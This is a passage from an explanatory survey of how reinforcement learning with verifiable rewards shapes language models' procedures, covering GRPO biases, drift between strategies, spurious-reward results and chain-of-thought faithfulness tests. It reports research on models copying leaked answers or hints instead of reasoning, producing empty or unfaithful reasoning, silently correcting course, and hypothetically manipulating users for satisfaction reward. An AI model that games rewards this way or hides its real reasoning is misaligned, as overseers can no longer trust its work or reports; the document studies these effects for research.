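With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so it makes sense that models learned to follow hints only when the hints were right more often than that. Surprisingly, they did so even though a better procedure was available. The models trained without hints learned to get 99% of the questions right when no hint was shown, while a model that follows every hint is right only as often as the hints are, which was about half the time in one of these runs.

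A likely explanation is that following hints earned reward immediately, whereas the small model still had to learn the arithmetic. Once nearly every response copied the hint, few responses contained calculation for training to reinforce. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and three runs per condition are too few to estimate how often this happens. The runs do show that the same reward and hint accuracy can produce opposite procedures.

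"Hitchhiking" suggests a trait that contributes nothing, like the word "Sure" in the example, but following hints did earn reward in these runs. A covariance doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures only whether a trait became more common along with the reinforced attempts, not why.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked features inside a two-billion-parameter model while it trained on word problems. They chose 15 features by how strongly each one's activity correlated with correct answers at the start. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation less active. These changes happened mostly within the first five updates, though accuracy kept improving afterward.

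When training could change every layer, the transmission term became important for some features. Over the first three updates, one feature had a selection term of about 0.10 and a transmission term of about −0.15. Training made the texts that activated the feature more common, but it also changed the model so that the same texts activated the feature less, and overall the feature's activity fell.

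In the hint experiment, the equation's estimates came within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over seeds. The equation is an identity that always holds with exact probabilities, so this agreement confirms only that a manageable number of samples can estimate it well. Computing ω requires the model from after the update, so the equation can account for a change but can't predict one, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge.

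### Separating the pressures

To decide what to fix, a developer needs to know why a trait spread with reinforcement, not only that it did. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively the training pressures that make traits more or less common, and the team tested it in several reinforcement learning setups. They want to identify which pressures make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can intervene on the cause. They also hope that measurements will help researchers settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

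The behavioral selection model addresses a similar question about what drives a model's behavior. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that influences what it does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that training reinforces it for the behavior it produces, and its final influence also depends on how likely it was to begin with. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that describing language models this way could improve alignment research because it may correspond better to how training works.

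The patterns underlying different procedures can also earn equal rewards. Suppose one pattern makes the model copy any answer it finds in the prompt, while another makes it work out what the verifier will accept and copy the leaked answer because it matches. Both produce the same final outputs on the example's problems, so the reward can't separate them. Which one prevails depends on how common each was at the start and how easily training strengthens it. Their outputs would differ on a task where the leaked answer is wrong and the verifier has the right one, if the model had some way to find that out.

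*Physics of RL* models this mathematically, comparing reasoning about reward with behavior that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesizes that more diverse training favors reward-seeking. Training on any kind of task can strengthen a pattern that applies to all of them, while a habit specific to one kind is strengthened only by training on that kind.

In the toy model, greater diversity can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability can be offset by multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor. The advantage depends on reinforcement in one environment carrying over to others. Whether that happens in large language models is an empirical question that can't be settled with the toy model.

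### Drift between equal procedures

Training may eliminate one of two procedures even if they start out equally common and equally successful. Algorithms such as GRPO learn from small groups of attempts, and a small group rarely contains the two in equal numbers. Suppose a group of eight has five successes by one procedure, two by the other and one failure. Each success gets an advantage of about +0.38, so the first procedure is reinforced five times and the second only twice. The first is then slightly more likely to appear in the next group. Biologists call the equivalent process in small populations genetic drift.

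*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) isolated this effect in a simulation. The policy chose among 300 possible responses, of which two sets of 20 earned the reward. Each set represented a different way of solving the problem (a "mode"), and the two modes began with equal probability. Their probabilities diverged during training, generally more with groups of 8 than with groups of 32. With an infinitely large group, there would be no sampling noise and the probabilities would stay equal.

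They then examined whether a mode can recover after becoming rare. They called a mode under-sampled when a group contains fewer than one example of it on average. Even when groups of eight contain exactly one example on average, about a third of them contain none. A mode missing from a group gets no reinforcement and loses probability when the others gain.

Li and colleagues ran 900 simulations with various group sizes and penalty strengths, starting some with one mode smaller than the other. In 832 of the 900, a mode became under-sampled within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those recovered in the next 200 updates, and in the typical run the mode's probability fell quickly toward zero.

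These recovery runs included a KL penalty, with β at 0.01 or 0.05. The two modes would have kept their original ratio at the optimum of the penalized objective, so when the penalty is this weak, the optimum is a poor guide to what training on small groups will produce.

Drift doesn't favor the procedure the designers wanted. Once the example's model is close to the filtered proportions, a group of eight contains on average 3.75 derived answers, 3 guessed ones and 1.25 copied ones. Copying, which the designers don't want, is then the closest to disappearing, but with different starting shares algebra could just as easily be. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the reward gives GRPO no signal, so this kind of drift continues only if some attempts fail.

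Models often produce less varied solutions after RLVR, and Dymetman and Li et al. explain this differently. Dymetman's small experiment computed every gradient exactly, so sampling can't have caused its collapse. The simulated policy in Li et al. could represent any distribution over its 300 responses, so a limited policy can't explain its loss of modes. In a toy setting, then, either sampling or a limited policy is enough by itself. Both are present in language models, and neither experiment shows which contributes more.

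Li and colleagues also tested a remedy on real language models. They sampled 128 responses to each training problem from the starting model and saved a varied selection of the correct ones. During reinforcement learning, they trained the policy on a saved solution whenever the policy had become less likely than the starting model to produce it.

Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, a model with half a billion parameters solved 44.2% of problems in at least one of eight attempts before GRPO training, 45.4% after ordinary GRPO and 46.9% after GRPO with replay. Accuracy on a single attempt was almost the same with replay (24.9%) as without it (24.8%). This fits the idea that ordinary training loses usable solutions, but the gain from replay is small, and training on additional correct solutions might help for other reasons.

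Loss of variety in language models is hard to measure, because not all variety is worth keeping. Yu, Li and Wu point out in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) that a model's outputs can become more uniform because it makes fewer errors, words the same solution more consistently, or has stopped using some correct strategies. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a model's choices are, falls in all three cases. One of the six training algorithms they compared drove the average entropy per token close to zero early on, but the models it trained still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test.

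To isolate the loss of strategies, Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions with valid reasoning by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies. Two strategies count as 2 if they are used equally often, but as about 1.4 if one is used 90% of the time. After training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, they found that the effective number had fallen in every case where they could estimate it reliably. They ran each algorithm only once per model size, so they couldn't measure how much the narrowing varies from run to run.

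Yu and colleagues call such narrowing harmful only if the model also solves fewer problems with many attempts, or does worse on unfamiliar problems. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems with many attempts, but Yu and colleagues describe this association as exploratory.

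## How the training algorithm itself changes the path

The formula that turns rewards into changes in the model can favor some paths over others even when the rewards don't. GRPO does this in several ways. Some come from deliberate choices to keep training stable, and others look more like accidents of implementation.

### One advantage for every token

Suppose the model in the running example makes four attempts at one equation, and two are right. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so right attempts get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1:

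| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with a wrong turn, later corrected | 200 | 1 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Copying the leaked answer | 20 | 1 | +1 | +0.05 |
| Sound algebra until a slip in the last line | 100 | 0 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Guessing without success | 400 | 0 | −1 | −0.0025 |

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as Chen, Li and colleagues note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), so the mistake in the first attempt and the line that corrects it both get +1. The correct algebra in the third attempt gets −1 because of a later slip.

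A step that makes no difference to success appears in both right and wrong attempts, so over many attempts the updates that make it more likely and less likely cancel on average. With small groups they don't cancel exactly, which is one reason the model drifts between equally good procedures. The cancellation also requires each token to be weighted by the full advantage of its attempt, which isn't the case in standard GRPO.

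### Dividing by length

The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each attempt before it averages over attempts. Each token's weight is therefore the last column of the table:

weight of a token = advantage of the attempt ÷ number of tokens in the attempt

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division biases the training. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the true gradient of the expected reward adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing by their number. The division favors short attempts among the right ones and long attempts among the wrong ones. In the example, each token of the copied answer is reinforced ten times as strongly as each token of the algebra, though both attempts earned the same reward. Each token of the 400-token guessing attempt gets a quarter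 of the penalty that each token of the near miss gets.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and traces much of it to the wrong responses. Training with a different method that has the same flaw led to longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones.

Researchers often take the growth of R1-Zero's responses during training as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspected that GRPO's length bias was partly responsible. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that divides neither by length nor by the standard deviation of the rewards. With both algorithms, responses got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong responses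 on the test problems substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. The bias therefore explains only part of the lengthening.

The bias also appears in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations, and all five divided by length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They speculate that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

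*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. If 1 attempt in 16 succeeds, that success gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success if half of them succeed. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. The division affects how much the model learns from each problem more than how it solves any particular one. It could still affect the mix of procedures, for instance if only copying works on the problems that are too hard for algebra.

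### Changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone

A KL penalty keeps equally rewarded attempts in their original proportions at the optimum, but it may also influence which part of a response training changes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, analyze a common form of the penalty, which charges each token

*r* − log *r* − 1, where *r* = reference model's probability ÷ policy's probability

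The penalty is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Doubling a token's probability adds a penalty of 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. Doing that to the five tokens of an answer adds about 1, while doing it to 300 tokens of reasoning adds about 58. If the reward depends only on the answer, they argue, changing the answer tokens raises it with a smaller penalty than changing the reasoning.

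Ye and colleagues analyze training without a verifier, where the model answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as right. They prove that this training can settle into a state where the model gives the same answer to every question. They treat the answer as a single choice from a list, with some parameters shared across all questions, and they assume that the model still explores and that the KL penalty is too weak to outweigh the reward.

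They observed such a collapse when they trained three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. Accuracy typically rose at first and then fell sharply, while each batch contained fewer different answers. Divergence from the reference model rose steeply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. In longer runs, accuracy fell to nearly zero while overall divergence stayed low, so low overall divergence does not show that a model still works.

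Blocking updates to the answer tokens prevented the collapse. Giving those tokens a quarter of their normal weight also kept training stable, but at half weight the model slowly got worse, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. These experiments show that training with majority voting collapses through updates to the answer tokens. They didn't compare different KL penalties, so they don't show that the penalty directs the change to those tokens.

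The theoretical argument also has a gap, because the penalty applies to changes in probabilities, not changes in the text. A model can switch from algebra to copying by changing the probability of a single early token and then continuing as the reference model would after that token. This replaces the whole path but incurs only a small penalty.

With a real verifier, repeating one answer to every question earns very little reward, and the models that Ye and colleagues trained on correct answers didn't collapse. The argument could still apply when the model can get the right answer without reasoning. In the running example, the model could write its usual algebra, mistakes included, and then put the leaked answer at the end. That would earn the full reward with almost no change to the reasoning tokens, but the answer would no longer come from the algebra.

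### Clipping

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of attempts. To stop the model from moving too far on the basis of old attempts, the algorithm limits how much each token can gain or lose. For each token it maximizes

min(ρ · *A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*)

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt, *A* is the advantage, and clip(…) keeps ρ within the given range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, an attempt with a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by 20%.

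The clipping limit affects rare tokens more than common ones. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a token with a probability of 0.02 to one with a probability of 0.85. The rare token's limit is 0.024. The common token's limit is 1.02, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit never stops it from rising. Shao, Li and colleagues argue that clipping therefore amplifies whatever the model already does often.

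If a coin flip decides each reward, every attempt is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, so without clipping the expected update is zero. With clipping, once a token's probability rises above its upper limit, updates can still lower it but can't raise it further, so on average it falls back. Once the probability drops below its lower limit, updates can only raise it. Since a very common token can cross the lower limit but not the upper one, clipping can only raise its probability on average.

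### Better scores from random rewards

Shao and colleagues tested what training does when the reward carries little or no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba specialized in mathematics, with 16 attempts per problem and no KL penalty, and varied only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. After 300 steps, its score had risen with every reward they tried:

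| What earned a reward of 1 | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer that the starting model often gave | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

A reward for wrong answers can still carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward reinforced mostly correct reasoning. This explanation can't account for the gain from rewards assigned by coin flip, which were unrelated to anything the model wrote.

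The model's procedure did change. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, which it couldn't run, so it predicted the output itself. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time. For those without code, the paper gives figures from 28% to 35%. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. With correct rewards, the share also rose quickly at first, but then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

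The team then encouraged code directly by making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 21.6 points. When the team rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. But on MATH-500, the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained under a similar restriction, so the switch to code can't be the whole explanation.

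The results mostly did not carry over to other model families. On Llama models and on OLMo, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, random and incorrect rewards generally gave no improvement and sometimes lowered scores. Most of these models wrote no code to begin with. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its responses, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without, so writing more code would have made it worse.

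Existing habits may also partly explain R1-Zero's best-known behavior, checking its own work. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote things like "wait" and went back over its steps. R1-Zero did this more often, but responses with such checks weren't necessarily more accurate.

### Memorized problems and the dispute over clipping

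The jump in scores looks less impressive because the model had probably seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and correctly answered only 2% of the truncated ones. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 problems were in its training data.

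Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training on correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

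The starting score was also misleadingly low. Liu and colleagues found that the same model solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with its usual prompt format and 69.0% with no format. Much of the apparent gain from training on random rewards therefore came from the model learning to do as well with the format as without it.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also include any question the model had learned to solve.

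Chen and colleagues accept that random rewards can raise scores but dispute that clipping is the reason. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had found no robust improvement without clipping, though some of their unclipped runs also improved or declined by chance. Chen and colleagues do agree that clipping makes a model's outputs more uniform, since outputs in their experiments became less varied with clipping and more varied without it.

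They also calculate that the clipping term is at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the rest of the update averages to zero, while a small bias in one direction can add up over many steps.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the full explanation either. Random rewards did little for a smaller Qwen model that may well have been contaminated too, but they helped a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Without clipping, the Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. But Chen and colleagues also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both R1 and the original Llama model, so the result doesn't rule contamination out.

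Their alternative explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models, because most of the attempts they reinforce are correct anyway. They calculate that if *c* of *G* attempts are correct, switching from accurate to random rewards reduces the correct attempts' total advantage by an expected *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*. That is all the advantage accurate rewards would have given them, so with random rewards they get none on average. The calculation can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why those models improve.

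In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability. The contamination undermines the idea that random rewards taught the model to reason better, but not the finding that it changed how it solved problems. The share of responses containing code rose from 65% to 95.6% under a reward that depended on neither the path nor the answer, so the direction of the change must have come from the starting model, the training algorithm or chance.

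### Spillover through shared weights

Even an algorithm without these biases can't train the answer separately from the reasoning. The same weights produce every token of a response, so an update that makes an answer more likely also shifts the probabilities of the words before it. For instance, if training makes a model's answers more cautious or polite, its chain of thought may change in the same way, even though the reward doesn't depend on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can change how a model's unscored reasoning reads.

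## Does rewarding answers produce sound reasoning?

Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning. Training that favors right answers should therefore favor sound reasoning, even if nobody checks the steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument as a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

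They call a chain of thought correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let *p* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, *u* the chance that such an attempt ends in the right answer, and *v* the same chance for an attempt with faulty reasoning. The average reward is then μ = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the groups are large, the average advantages are

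correct reasoning: (*u* − μ)/σ = (1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*)/σ

faulty reasoning: (*v* − μ)/σ = −*p*(*u* − *v*)/σ

As long as *u* is greater than *v*, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

The theorem holds in the example with the leaked answers, but it guarantees less than it seems to. If every right answer the model derives comes from a flawless derivation, and guessing and copying count as faulty, then flawless derivations make up 30% of attempts and are always right. The other 70%, the faulty attempts, are right about 49% of the time. A flawless derivation gets an advantage of +0.75, and the faulty attempts get −0.32 on average.

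Within that average, failed derivations get −1.33, guesses get +0.33 on average, and copied answers get +0.75, the same as flawless derivations. Training therefore makes copying more common as well. If the model learns to avoid all its failures, *u* and *v* are both 1 and training no longer favors correct reasoning. At that point, algebra makes up 47% of attempts.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that *u* may not be greater than *v* at the start. A model can pick up wrong habits in pretraining that happen to lead to right answers, and rewarding those answers would then reinforce the habits.

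### Learning to take steps

The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't solve without intermediate steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study such a task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The model receives the links of two separate chains of points, in no particular order, and a starting point on one of them. It has to name the last point of that chain. It writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is the correct one.

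Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can reliably name the right point in a single step once the chains are long enough. The model has to write intermediate points first, and the reward doesn't specify which ones. The model can follow the links forward to the end, or it can wander along the right chain, stepping backward most of the time and forward occasionally, until it reaches the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that both methods can earn a reward as close to 1 as one likes.

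They also prove that training leads to the direct method if enough of the examples start near the end of a chain. Training time then grows no faster than the square of the chain's length. If every example starts far from the end, training time grows exponentially with the chain's length, so the model learns practically nothing on long chains.

The difference comes from how an untrained model fails. It sometimes jumps to an unrelated point, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. On a long problem a jump is almost certain, so the reward is almost random whatever else the model does. On a short problem, the model can reach the end in a few forward steps before it jumps, so the reward reinforces stepping forward, which also solves long problems when repeated.

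The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer and assumes that the model already steps forward more often than backward, which rules out a start near the wandering method. In experiments without this assumption, the model still learned the direct method. With chains of 12 points, it got 99.3% of test problems right and went straight to the end in 94.2%.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B on a similar task written in words. Each problem listed equations such as "one variable equals another plus 3" in random order, including some irrelevant to the question. The reward depended on the answer and the format, and the prompt didn't explain how to reason. The trained model got 98.9% of the problems right, and every correct solution mentioned only the variables it needed.

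The mix of training problems also mattered here. On problems that take 14 steps, a model trained on problems of 1 to 14 steps scored 95.7%, and one trained on problems of at most 9 steps scored 80.6%. A model trained on problems of at most 4 steps scored 1.2%, though it also failed to follow the required format in most responses. Training only on 14-step problems gave worse results on them than training on the full range.

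### Counting an answer only if the reasoning is right

Models have more ways to get the right answer by luck on problems from real mathematics competitions. Researchers often score models on these problems with pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts is right. A model trained with RLVR usually beats its starting model when *K* is small, but the starting model tends to catch up as *K* grows. Some researchers conclude that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

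Wen and colleagues argue that pass@K credits the starting model with too many lucky hits. The answers in AIME, the competition they rely on most, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If *D* of *G* sampled attempts meet this standard,

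CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) ÷ C(*G*, *K*)

where C(*m*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* attempts from *m*.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR and used a smaller reasoning model to judge each chain of thought several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K at every *K* up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems are newer than the starting model's training data. The advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on Minerva, which has many physics questions.

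Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked what share of right answers came with correct reasoning. The share rose from the first steps onward, which supports the theorem. But on the easier questions, the model's answers were soon almost all right, and after 180 steps a substantial fraction of them still relied on flawed reasoning. Under GRPO, the model stops learning from a question once every attempt at it succeeds, so the reward can't remove the remaining flaws.

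These findings all depend on a language model's judgment of long mathematical arguments. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found it fairly reliable, but they acknowledge that it accepts some flawed arguments and rejects some sound ones.

### An early comparison with human judges

Several years earlier, researchers at DeepMind had human judges examine the reasoning behind right answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. Over several rounds, the outcome-based version wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer. The process-based version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

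The judges then looked at solutions with the right final answer and marked the first step with a major mistake. The trace error is the share of these solutions that contain a mistake:

| What the model learned from | How it chose among its 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
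| Right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of feedback produced similar numbers of right answers, but the model trained on answers more often reached them by faulty steps. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses every two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

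Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Yet its predictions agreed with human labels for the steps more often (85% of the time) than with the correctness of the final answers (77%). The researchers suspect that recognizing a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

When they trained on this reward model's score instead of checking the answer directly, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% for the model that had never trained on human solutions. Because the reward model's input includes the steps, its score is a process reward, even though nobody labeled any steps to train it.

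The trace errors are rough estimates. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both judges marked it, and 31.7% if one judge was enough. The models also differed in more than their feedback, since only one of them had human solutions to imitate. A cleaner comparison is between the model trained on human solutions and the same model after it was also rewarded for right answers. With majority voting, its rate of wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference too small to mean much. So in this case rewarding answers didn't repair the reasoning or clearly damage it.

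Uesato and colleagues thought mathematics was a favorable case for rewarding only answers, because a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other fields, bad behavior can increase the reward. For example, an assistant trained on users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate them.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't use

A chain of thought can be free of mistakes and still have nothing to do with how the model got its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) developed two measures to test for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

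The first is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. They cut off the chain of thought after its first *k* tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let *p*ₖ be the probability it then gives to the answer *y* that it reached with all *T* tokens, and *p*ₜ its probability for *y* after the full chain. Then

CIR = (1/*T*) · Σ over *k* from 1 to *T* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it compares two yes-or-no distributions whose probabilities of "yes" are *p*ₖ and *p*ₜ. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

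Suppose the model in the running example solves an equation by algebra, and the probability of its answer jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through. Its CIR, computed with natural logarithms, is about 0.25. If the model instead copies the leaked answer after writing algebra that doesn't affect it, the probability may be 95% from the first token, which would make the CIR 0.

The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning or SR, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain of thought, which leaves *z*′, and give the rest to another language model, GPT-4o mini. It works out an answer once with the question *x* and once without it:

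SR = 1 if answer(*x*, *z*′) = answer(*z*′), and 0 otherwise

Vague reasoning scores low because the second model can't work out an answer from it without the question. A high score is weaker evidence, since reasoning can leave out steps and still indicate an answer. Neither measure checks whether the steps are correct.

Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B before and after RLVR on 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix operations and number puzzles. They trained a separate copy of the model for each task, using 20,000 examples. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, which means the model's answer was more or less fixed before it began to reason. Tasks with low scores before training tended to have low scores afterward.

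Other models also scored low. Training Llama 3.2-3B on a number puzzle called futoshiki shrank its chain of thought to the words "reasoning process here", the placeholder in the prompt that marked where its reasoning should go.

Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. They were 18 points more accurate on the tasks where at least one measure ended high. So the reasoning that had become empty was mostly reasoning that hadn't been improving accuracy, and a reward for answers gave the model no incentive to keep it meaningful.

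GRPO's length bias does not seem to explain such short, empty reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained models on five of the tasks with Dr. GRPO, which removes that bias, and the reasoning was just as uninformative. Model size seems to matter more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on most tasks, whereas SR generally rose during training for one with 7 billion.

### Two remedies

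Reasoning might fail to help because a task doesn't need it, or because the model never finds reasoning that would help. To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and showed the model a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote the solutions. The training used only their reasoning and left out the final answers. After the reinforcement learning that followed, the approximate scores were:

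| Worked solutions shown | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. Reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but the original model didn't produce useful reasoning often enough for the reward to reinforce it, so it ended up answering without reasoning.

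The second remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added SR or CIR to the reward for the answer:

reward = reward for the answer + weight × SR (or CIR)

Calculating CIR at ten points in the chain of thought, instead of at every token, saved computation. A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally also raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. On tasks the model could hardly ever solve, the added reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

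A model can raise its SR without reasoning better by copying the question into its chain of thought, since the second language model then has the question whether or not it is given separately. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of SR that also deletes any paraphrase of the question. The models trained with the added reward also improved on the stricter version, so copying the question doesn't explain the gains.

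That check doesn't test whether the added detail is correct, and in some of the sample responses it isn't. One puzzle is to find how many swaps it takes to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The trace from a model trained with the CIR reward looks much more concrete than the one from ordinary training, but it isn't a solution. The model fills two lists with about twenty numbers each, without calculating any of them, and gives 557 as the answer.

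### Newer tests of faithfulness

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests this by planting a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's chain of thought and letting the model continue. To pass, the model has to stay consistent from its reasoning to its answer, both with and without the planted argument. It may change course only if it identifies what was wrong. The planted argument must also change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

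Twelve openly available models failed this test in about half of cases. A common failure was the silent correction, in which the model dropped the flawed argument and gave a different answer without explaining why.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training:

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| After training on example responses | 60.1% | 61.4% |
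| After reinforcement learning as well | 46.3% | 50.9% |

In both families, the pass rate fell by more than ten points when developers added reinforcement learning after training on examples. A version of MiMo that skipped the examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to the starting model scored 58.7%, almost the same as before, so rewarding answers doesn't automatically lower the pass rate.

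The test also counts a model as failing if it spots the planted mistake, explains it and returns to its original answer, because the argument hasn't changed the model's conclusion. This flaw could affect the comparison, since reinforcement learning may make models better at this kind of recovery. But Han and colleagues report that most failures came from inconsistency, and a smaller part from planted arguments that had no effect.

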